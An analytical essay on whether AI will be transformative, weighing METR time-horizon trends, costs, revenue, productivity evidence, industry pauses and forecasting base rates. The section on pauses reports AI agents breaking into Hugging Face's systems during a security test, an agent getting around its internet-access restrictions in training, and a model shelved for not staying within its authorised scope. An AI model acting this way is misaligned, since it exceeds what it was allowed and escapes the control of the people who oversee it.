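Forecasters who predict next year's AI benchmark scores well may still not know whether AI will change the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. Another approach is to judge AI by the six tests applied earlier to solar power and the technologies that stalled. Since useful chatbots already exist, the tests here apply to the promise of transformative AI.

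### The trend in task length

The most widely quoted measure of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit. Skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long each task takes. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50%.

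*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a horizon of about 30 seconds for the model behind the first ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached 12 hours, but METR's confidence interval for that figure ran from 5 to 66 hours.

The interval was so wide because METR had run short of hard tasks. To estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model cannot do, and METR (2026) had already noted in January that relatively few remained for the latest models. If a model solves nearly every task up to 16 hours long, the data would fit a 50% success rate at 20 hours or at 60.

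In November 2026, METR added much longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, slightly faster than before.

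The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, shows a similar trend. Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that a rise of about five points on the index has corresponded to one doubling of METR's horizon at 80% success. The index has been rising by about 14 points a year, which implies that the horizon doubles every 4.3 months. The two measures are not independent, because they cover many of the same models and use similar tests. Epoch AI found strong evidence of faster progress since 2023 in three of four measures. It links the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, but says it cannot determine a precise growth rate.

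### What the tasks leave out

A model that succeeds half the time is not reliable enough for most jobs. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Extrapolating the same curve to 95% success gives about two minutes, but Marcus complains in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that nobody has data at 95% or 99%.

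METR's original tasks were also tidier than ordinary work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR acknowledges: a computer can score every task, no task involves dealing with other agents, and few tasks penalize mistakes. Witkin also objects that the human times came from a very small and biased sample of people.

Tasks with checkable answers probably make AI look more capable than it is, because companies train models by rewarding correct answers, and computers can easily check mathematics and code. Nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice, so METR added tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models did much worse on them. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.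 In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, which includes figures on the company's own researchers' work, reports that the success rate of the company's agents on tasks that would take a person two to four hours doubled between March and October 2026. The last two rows of the table are rough calculations that treat the tasks as three and six hours long and assume the kind of curve METR uses.

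| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied horizon at 50% success | 55 minutes | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| Implied horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

On this estimate, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's pace, while the 80% horizon barely changed. The 80% figures are less certain because they lie outside the range of the data, but Naam's estimates are similar. After adjusting for unclear tasks and faulty tools, he puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Optimists and sceptics may therefore both be describing the same models correctly.

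Naam calculates that the horizons people infer from benchmarks are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Part of the gap arises because METR timed skilled outsiders, and an expert who knows a project can work up to ten times faster. A tenfold adjustment would leave a gap of three or four times. Researchers probably also give their agents harder tasks as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress.

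AI only partly meets the test for a measured trend. The trend is steep and has lasted for years, but it measures success on tasks whose results can be checked, and transformative AI would also have to be reliable on tasks whose results can't be. Airliner speeds had similarly been rising before Concorde, but passengers turned out to care more about price.

### Cheap tokens and expensive tasks

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text about three quarters of a word long. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark. Even the low end is far faster than solar panel prices ever fell. Yet customers' bills have gone up. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $1,500 worth of AI a day in September 2026 and $2,400 in October.

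When people use more, their bills can rise even as prices fall. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on OpenAI's figures, says that agents' daily working time per researcher grew from half an eight-hour workday to 5.7 workdays. More than two thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once.

What matters to a buyer is the price of a finished task. If each attempt costs a in tokens and c in someone's time to check it, and succeeds with probability s, the average price of a success is

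(a + c) / s.

Suppose an attempt costs $20 in tokens, half an hour of checking costs $75, and the success rate is 46%. A finished task costs about $207. If tokens became free, that cost would fall by only a fifth, to $163. Raising the success rate to 80% would cut it by over 40%, to $119. Making tokens cheaper eventually stops helping, as happened with cheaper turbines in wind power.

METR has tried to measure when AI is cheaper than human work. Its "expenditure horizon", described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, is the budget at which an AI agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper for budgets below that point, and the person is cheaper above it. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models had up to $10,000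 each per run, and their horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%.

The human cost in this comparison is very uncertain, and models newer than these may do better. Still, the result, like OpenAI's figures, suggests that AI is good value for small tasks and becomes worse value as tasks get larger.

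### Who is paying

AI has clearly found buyers at each step. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI developers, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. By May 2026, it was growing at a rate of eightfold a year.

The latest revenue figures are unaudited and come from anonymous sources. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion, and Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Both figures are revenue from a recent period scaled up to a full year, so they overstate what the companies took in over the previous twelve months. Anthropic has since listed its shares and must now publish audited accounts, which should provide better figures.

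Individuals adopted AI much faster than businesses did. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, less than three years after its launch. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, citing a Census Bureau survey, reported in August 2026 that the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months.

Spending on data centres exceeds this revenue. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to a count in Tom's Hardware. If the equipment lasts five years, the companies must recover $145 billion a year from that one year's spending, before electricity and wages. OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue running at about $135 billion a year. The comparison is crude, because the four companies also build data centres for ordinary cloud computing and have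 AI income of their own, and OpenAI and Anthropic pay them part of what they earn. But next year's spending will add a similar amount to recover, so revenue has to keep growing quickly for the investment to pay off.

### More activity than results

Customers who pay for AI expect to gain from it, but they may be wrong. Most reports of higher productivity are based on activity, such as lines of code written, because results take longer to appear and are harder to count.

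MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180%, while software releases rose by 30% and downloads did not rise to match. People still have to decide what to build, test it and persuade others to use it. A 30% increase in releases is large by historical standards, but someone who saw only the coding figure would expect releases to nearly triple.

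Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) concludes that coding agents must have at least doubled the output of an Anthropic researcher, though this is the personal opinion of one METR researcher and some colleagues reject it. Kwa's conclusion assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. If code turned into results at the rate Demirer and colleagues observed, eight times the code would mean about 1.7 times the output. That figure is a guess, because Demirer and colleagues studied different people doing different work.

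People give even higher numbers when asked how much AI helps them. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's newest internal model made them 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, and had earlier criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey, partly because people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

OpenAI asked a better question, which was what researchers would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team. Researchers who would accept that trade think 60% of the team with agents could do as much as the whole team without them, which implies that agents make each person at least 1.7 times as productive. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* points out that OpenAI's measures of activity do not by themselves establish that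 science is progressing faster.

The gains are harder to find outside the AI companies. McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Recent adopters may need more time, and competition can force companies to pass savings on to customers before they show up as profit. But a company that waited a year does not seem to have lost much, so AI scores "partly" on quick gains for adopters.

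AI also scores "partly" on the absence of a substitute, because human workers can already do most of what it does, and employers know how to hire and supervise them. Humans are a poor substitute only for work that is too large or too urgent for people, such as searching millions of lines of code for security flaws.

### From a demonstration to a service

Self-driving cars show how long it can take to make an impressive machine reliable. In 2005 five robot cars finished a 132-mile desert course in a contest run by the US military's research agency. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use its self-driving cars within five years. Ford promised in 2016 to mass-produce a car with no steering wheel by 2021. Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year.

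All three dates passed without the promised cars. Google's sister company Waymo opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public in October 2020, but only around Phoenix. Argo AI, which was developing Ford's system, closed in 2022. General Motors stopped funding its Cruise taxis in 2024, a year after one dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. By early 2026 Waymo was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, while Uber was handling about 270 million trips a week worldwide.

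The delay came largely from rare events. If a car drives n miles without a crash, its true crash rate could still be as high as about 3/n per mile (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). A car that completes a 1,000-mile demonstration without a crash could therefore still crash every 330 miles on average. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher than human drivers'.

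AI agents can earn money long before they reach that standard, because a person can reject bad code before anyone runs it. A passenger in a driverless car has no such chance to stop a bad turn. This is a good reason to expect AI to spread faster than driverless cars did, though it applies less to work where mistakes are expensive or hard to spot. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, argues that a new record for how long models can work alone will not by itself persuade companies to hand over control.

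### Rivals, pauses and a shelved model

No single buyer or builder could end AI development by pulling out, the way Nixon ended the Moon landings. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all train leading models, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Xiaomi are not far behind. Several of these companies also publish models that anyone can download and run, and nobody can recall a model once it is published. In September 2026 the best of these open models scored about 46 on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines several benchmarks, while the leading closed model scored 58. AI therefore gets a "yes" for having several groups close to the goal, although it is hard to tell how close they are.

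Developers held back some of their AI work in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training, and OpenAI paused most work with its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests.

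These decisions delayed public access only slightly, and by late November OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a two-week halt to all progress would leave it only about 8% shorter than it would otherwise have been. The blogger Zvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes Astra as very capable but prone to straying from what the user wanted, so the problem that stopped the earlier release may remain.

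The pauses also redirected work. OpenAI says that the documented time its staff spent on safety rose by 77% between January and September, and that it rose faster after the Hugging Face attack. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept training new models without releasing them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of them finished training between July and October, and that Anthropic's researchers used its most capable internal model in their own work. Holding back a release does little to slow a developer that keeps using the model itself, although it does slow customers and competitors.

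Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) supported the call, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, disagreed. So far the restraint has been voluntary and short, and supporters of a slower pace are trying to make it last. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that Amodei has published proposals for legislation and that OpenAI has agreed to let in some outside evaluators. A serious accident could also change the politics quickly, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power.

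### Chips, power and investors' money

AI once benefited from inputs that other industries had paid to develop. In 2012, researchers trained image-recognition models on graphics chips that Nvidia had developed for video games. But in the quarter to July 2026, data centres accounted for $89 billion of Nvidia's $96 billion in revenue, Fortune reported. Chips would still improve if spending on AI collapsed, but probably more slowly, so AI scores "partly" on whether its inputs improve for other reasons.

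Electricity also limits AI's growth. Epoch AI put the largest working AI data centre at about 946 megawatts in September 2026, roughly the output of one nuclear reactor. A company can order more chips within a year, but a new power station or transmission line usually takes several years to build.

Investors pay for all this because they expect AI to keep improving, an expectation based partly on METR's chart. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares the chart with Moore's law and reports that AI companies compete over their scores on it. The chart has become a target, much as the chip industry's road map did. But if the trend slowed, investors might cut their spending, which would slow the trend further.

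An AI bust would leave less behind than the railway and internet crashes did. Fibre-optic cables laid in 1999 were still useful ten years later, whereas newer AI chips usually make old ones uneconomic within about five years. Buildings and power connections last longer, and so would published research methods.

### Normal technology or a feedback loop

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best-known argument that AI will transform the economy slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it with electricity and the internet. They call AI "normal" because they expect people and institutions to set the pace and the effects to take decades. A normal technology can still be important, since electricity changed nearly everything.

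Narayanan and Kapoor separate inventing a method, building products with it, getting people to use them, and reorganising work around them. Different things limit the speed of each stage. Factories gained little from electricity at first because owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and changed little else. The big gains came about forty years after the first power stations, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory. On this view, a better AI model speeds up only the first stage. A hospital, for example, would still have to test a product built on the model, train its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes.

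The evidence on profits and releases fits this argument well, but revenue fits it less well because few technologies have gained so many paying customers so quickly. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that the models' weak results on METR's open-ended tasks did not surprise him.

The opposing argument is that AI is different because it can speed up its own development. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November 2026. It found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, and it attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI.

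If AI caused 80% of the 0.9 increase, it added about 0.7 to the old pace of 1, and everything else added 0.2. People, computing power and other inputs would still account for more than 60% of the current pace. This agrees with what METR heard from Anthropic's researchers, who mostly use AI as an assistant.

Whether such a loop keeps accelerating depends on how much each generation of models speeds up research and how much harder the next one is to develop. Suppose a generation takes 12 months to develop, and each generation makes research 1.5 times as fast. If the next generation is no harder to develop, it takes 8 months, the one after that takes 5.3, and any number of generations would fit into three years. If each generation is 1.5 times as hard to develop as the last, every one takes 12 months. If each is twice as hard, the intervals grow to 16 months and then 21. METR saw no evidence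 of a major bottleneck over the next 12 months but said it was not confident about this.

There are good reasons to treat the 1.9 with caution. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists several that METR itself gave, including that the index covers easily checked tasks and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. That may be true, but without the evidence outsiders cannot check the most important claim.

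Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, which is easier than leading. OpenAI's own version of the Epoch index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 1.2 times the 14 points a year that Epoch measured from late 2024. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. This can be true even if METR is right about training compute, because money also buys staff, data and experiments.

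On the other side, Zvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that looking only at public models hides the change, because the best models are now internal. He also notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's own staff had not expected a large speed-up either, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the result.

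The two arguments could both be right, because AI could improve twice as fast inside a few companies while hospitals and factories adopted it at the usual pace. They conflict directly only if AI becomes able to do whole jobs without employers having to reorganise around it. AI's weak results on judgment and on long, messy tasks suggest that it cannot do this yet.

### AI beside the stalled technologies

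AI scores "yes" on the tests for rival groups and buyers, and "partly" on the other four. Every stalled technology scored at least one "no". But nuclear power in 1967 would have had three "yes" scores, so a good result doesn't guarantee that a technology will deliver on its early hype.

AI most resembles 3D printing in its costs. An AI agent beats a person on small budgets and loses on large ones, much as a printer is cheaper than a mould for short production runs and more expensive for long ones. But the boundary has moved faster for AI. Printing's break-even volume rises slowly at first as prints get cheaper, while METR's expenditure horizon, which marks the boundary for AI, went from zero to a few thousand dollars between GPT-5 and models released within about a year of it.

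Like Bitcoin, AI depends on expectations. High valuations help AI companies raise money, and the progress it funds seems to justify the valuations. But a Bitcoin owner profits only if someone later pays more for the coin, whereas most of OpenAI's customers pay for answers or code they can use today. They would stop paying if these were useless, regardless of the company's share price.

Like Apollo, AI relies on enormous spending by a small number of organisations, some of which say they are in a race with a foreign rival. Apollo had nothing to sell during its development, but AI companies sell each model while they develop the next one, as SpaceX sells internet access while it develops Starship. AI companies still need far more money than their customers provide.

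Nuclear power is the most worrying comparison because it also looked promising before safety problems and huge construction projects held it back. AI has had its first serious accidents, and its data centres are among the largest construction projects in the world. However, reactor designers had to wait years to learn from their mistakes, whereas AI developers can train a new model within months and copy it at almost no cost. This gives them many more chances to fix problems.

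## How to use past disappointments in a forecast of transformative AI

Comparing AI with nuclear power or 3D printing suggests ways AI could stall, but not how likely a stall is. To estimate that likelihood, a forecaster has to combine the record of past technologies with evidence about AI itself. The calculation is simple, but choosing which past technologies to count is much harder, and that choice can move the estimate from close to zero to 95%.

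### From a base rate to a probability

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, is simplest with odds. A 40% chance of success means 40 chances of success for every 60 of failure, or odds of 2:3. The rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the technology is going to succeed, divided by the chance of seeing it if the technology is going to fail.

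Suppose a forecaster starts from The Economist's estimate that about 40% of technologies in Gartner's trough recover, then learns that one of them multiplies its revenue every year. If half of the technologies that recover grow like that, and a tenth of the others do, the likelihood ratio is 5. The odds of recovery rise from 2:3 to 10:3, a probability of about 77%.

Another forecaster might start from the 1967 forecasts about computers and communication, about 80% of which came true. That gives odds of 4:1, and the same evidence raises them to 20:1, or about 95%. If the evidence had been equally strong in the other direction, the two forecasters would have ended up at 12% and 44%. (The ratio of 5 is only an illustration, since nobody seems to have counted how often fast revenue growth comes before a recovery.)

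### Why neither number is a forecast of transformative AI

The 77% is the chance that a technology returns to widespread use, which is a far weaker outcome than a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. If one in fifty recovered technologies caused a change that large, the chance of such a change would be about 1.5%. But that isn't a forecast of transformative AI either, because nobody expected most of the technologies on Gartner's charts to have that large an effect.

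AI may not be in a "trough of disillusionment". Gartner put generative AI there in 2025, but the leading developers' revenue was growing several-fold a year. If it isn't in a trough, The Economist's 40% success rate doesn't apply, and the magazine gave no rate for technologies that never fell into one.

The 95% figure has a different problem. The 1967 forecasts about computers did well largely because they extended trends that were already visible. A forecaster who chooses these forecasts as a reference class because AI also has a steady trend, and then raises the odds because of that trend, counts the trend twice.

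Suppose the class had 100 forecasts and 80 came true. Suppose also that a steady trend supported 76 of the 80 successes (95%) and 18 of the 20 failures (90%). The likelihood ratio is then 1.06 instead of 5, and the trend raises the probability that a forecast comes true from 80% to 81%. Evidence can change a forecast only if it appears at different rates among the successes and failures in the chosen class.

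### Choosing the reference class

Several classes have some claim to include AI, and they give very different base rates.

| Reference class | Outcome | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies in Gartner's trough | Recovered | About 40% |
| 1967 forecasts about computers and communication | Came true by about 2000 | About 80% |
| All 100 of Kahn and Wiener's 1967 forecasts | Came true by about 2000 | About 45% |
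| Famous early promises about AI, such as Herbert Simon's | Came true on time | None |
| Centuries since farming began | A change on the scale of the industrial revolution started | About 2% |

A narrow reference class resembles AI more closely but contains fewer cases. The early promises about AI are the closest match in subject, but they are few, and people remember them because they were wrong. The last row covers the outcome being forecast, but it has only two successes, farming and industry, and in most of the centuries it covers nobody was trying to build anything like AI.

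There is no formula for picking the right reference class, but a forecaster can at least choose before looking up the rates, try several classes, and check whether the conclusion changes. For transformative AI it does change, so anyone who wants a high or a low estimate can find a respectable class that supports it.

A low base rate shows how strong the evidence for transformative AI has to be. A forecaster who starts from 2%, or odds of 1:49, needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 49 to reach an even chance. A good demonstration isn't enough, but stronger evidence could be. For example, AI systems that write most of their developers' code would be surprising in a century without transformative AI.

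3D printing, Bitcoin and Apollo can't be used to estimate how often technologies disappoint, because they were chosen for having disappointed people. They are more useful for identifying the points at which a technology can fall short of what was promised.

### What hype is evidence of

Hype is a bad sign, as sceptics often take it to be, only if people hyped a larger share of the technologies that failed than of those that succeeded. Suppose 1,000 inventions turned out as follows.

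| | Hyped | Not hyped |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 40 | 10 |
| Failed | 95 | 855 |

In this table, 5% of all the inventions succeeded, compared with 30% of the hyped ones (40 out of 135). Hype was eight times as common among successes as among failures, so it was a good sign, but 70% of the hyped inventions still failed. An enthusiast and a sceptic could each cite one of these figures and wrongly think it refuted the other.

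The numbers are hypothetical, but the pattern is plausible, since most inventions fail without the public ever hearing of them. Nobody knows the real ratio, because nobody has a list of inventions that records how much hype each one attracted.

All the technologies in Gartner's trough were hyped, so a sceptic who starts from the 40% and then lowers AI's chances because it is overhyped counts the hype twice, just as the optimist counted the trend twice. Hype would justify a further adjustment only if AI attracted a different kind of hype from the rest of the class. Vague promises from people raising money may well be more common among failures than dated forecasts from people with nothing to sell, but AI has attracted plenty of both.

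### Capability, use and transformation

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published by RAND, separates three stages that people often merge: what AI can do, how widely people deploy it, and how much it changes society. A forecast of transformative AI needs a probability for each stage, given that the previous stage has happened.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI becomes able to do most jobs by some date, a 70% chance that it then comes into wide use, and a 30% chance that wide use then transforms the economy. The chance of all three is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.3, or about 13%. Each row below changes only one of these probabilities.

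| Change | Chance of transformation |
|---|---|
| None | 13% |
| Capability is certain | 21% |
| Capability is half as likely | 6% |
| Wide use is certain once AI is capable | 18% |
| Transformation is certain once AI is in wide use | 42% |

Even certainty that AI will become capable enough would raise the forecast only to 21%, so people who follow benchmarks closely can learn a lot about the first step and still know little about the outcome. But a stall at any step can keep a technology from delivering what was predicted. Nuclear reactors worked, but utilities stopped ordering them. Bitcoin found millions of buyers and still didn't protect their savings from inflation.

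The chain is too simple in two ways. Developers fund better models partly with money from customers, so a stall in use would also make the first step less likely. AI might also transform the world without the second step, wide use. Karnofsky's definition allows for AI that does the work of scientists, which could change the world through a few laboratories while most offices carried on as before. If that has a 10% chance when AI is capable but not widely used, it adds 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1, or about 2 percentage points, to the forecast.

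### Economists doubt the last step

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure the steps separately. It surveyed economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public between October 2025 and February 2026, and described three levels that AI might reach by 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses every freelance software engineer and paralegal, shortens years of research to months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. A task counted only if AI could do it as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

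The economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. They gave 47% to a "moderate" scenario in which AI can do almost any freelance programming job that takes a person five days. Yet their median forecast for US economic growth was 2.5% a year in both 2030 and 2050, barely above the recent average of 2.4%.

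Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050, while the median AI expert expected 5.3%. The extra point of growth in the economists' forecast would make the American economy 25% larger in 2050. That is a big gain but far short of the Industrial Revolution, which eventually raised growth from a small fraction of a percent a year to several percent.

Karnofsky thought AI that could do most jobs for what human workers cost would quite likely transform the world, but the typical economist in this survey apparently disagrees. Many respondents reasoned from past technologies, pointing out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and the time it takes to build power stations and data centres.

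The median seems low for the world the scenario describes. If machines match people on cost and reliability at most physical and mental work, slow growth would have to come from regulation, habit or physical shortages, and companies would have strong reasons to get around all three. Such machines could also help redesign workplaces to make use of them, which electricity could not do for factories. But the economists were far from certain, and a typical 80% range for 2050 was 1% to 7%.

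Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagree about long-run growth mainly because they expect different effects from very capable AI, and much less because of different expectations about the rate of AI progress. Published estimates of those effects differ just as widely. The study cites the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term. It also cites Erdil and Besiroglu, two founders of Mechanize, who think explosive growth by 2100 is about as likely as not if AI can broadly replace human labour.

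### What the current forecasts are about

Most published "AI timelines" concern only the first step. Four of the best known come from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, the forecasting website Metaculus, the AI Futures Project and AI Impacts.

The panel's answers, from April and May 2026, are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Metaculus combines predictions from anyone who takes part, and its dates below come from its question list of 26 July 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). AI Impacts surveyed researchers for *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the main results.

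| Forecast | Made in | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | July 2026 | One system passes a fixed set of tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | July 2026 | One system passes harder tests, including robotics | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project (Kokotajlo) | Early 2026 | An AI company would rather lose its software engineers than its AI coding tools | Mid-2028 |
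| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AI outperforms a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, tasks | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, occupations | December 2024 | Machines can fully automate every occupation | 2098 |

The dates span seventy years, but much of that range comes from the third column. If an AI company replaced its programmers in 2028 and a good lawyer still outperformed every model in 2045, both forecasts would look sound. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October poll of 103 researchers in which 22% said we already have artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual work. Those researchers were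 very unlikely to be using the panel's definition.

The expert panel's 2050 date for AGI applies only if most panellists agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely. On the same condition, experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% somewhere around 2057. The definition of AGI is also demanding, because AI has to do at least 90% of the tasks in each occupation better than a professional at the 90th percentile, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

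The same experts gave higher probabilities when the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI's impact. On a scale that ranks technologies by impact, they gave AI a 24% chance of reaching the level of agriculture by 2040 and an 11% chance of reaching the next level, that of the rise of humans. These add up to a 35% chance of something like transformative AI, compared with about 20% for AGI by almost the same date. The comparison is inexact because it mixes averages and medians, and some experts may think AI can transform the world before it outperforms every kind of professional. But part of the gap probably arises because people answer questions about "impact" loosely.

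The AI Impacts survey's forecast was 2042 for machines that can do every task and 2098 for machines that can do every occupation. RAND attributes the gap in an earlier round to deployment, saying that full automation requires AI to be in economic use. But AI Impacts defines full automation as the point when "machines could be built" to do any occupation better and more cheaply, so both forecasts are about capability. Jobs consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 56-year gap suggests that many respondents have no settled view, and that either date should have very wide margins of error.

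Only 10% of those invited replied, and researchers at leading AI companies were probably under-represented because they now publish less. The answers are also two years old. The predicted date for AI to be able to do every task moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in 2023 and then to 2042, so a survey taken today might well give an earlier date.

In an update later in 2026, the AI Futures Project explained that its forecast dates assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Anyone who wants to know what will actually happen has to allow for delays, just as anyone reading NASA's 1969 plans had to ask about the budget.

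Its preferred method can be reproduced by hand. The method assumes that coding uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up programmers) minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 in mid-2026, expected that it would need to reach about 20, and thought that uplift minus one doubled every five months. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. That is 21 months, which points to the spring of 2028.

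The doubling time is the weakest number in this calculation. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. The past figures imply that the value added by AI doubled every seven months, but the expected one implies a doubling every 20 months. At that rate, the 4.2 doublings would take about seven years. Value is not the same as coding speed, and METR suspects that people overstate both the level and the gains. Still, the respondents clearly didn't expect the earlier exponential growth to continue.

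The project also extrapolated from METR's time horizon and from AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo finds this encouraging. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the same few people chose the parameters for every method, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views.

### What divides the forecasters

People who extend today's trends assume that today's methods are enough. In the October poll, only 19% of the researchers agreed, while 52% thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. The poll was small, but it shows that researchers disagree. Breakthroughs don't follow a schedule, so someone who thinks one is necessary should spread their forecast over many decades.

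Forecasters also disagree about whether success at coding will carry over to other work. The AI Futures Project starts from coding because companies can use AI that codes well to speed up AI research, which would then improve AI at everything else. The expert panel's definition requires AI to succeed in every occupation separately, so it won't be met until AI succeeds in the hardest one.

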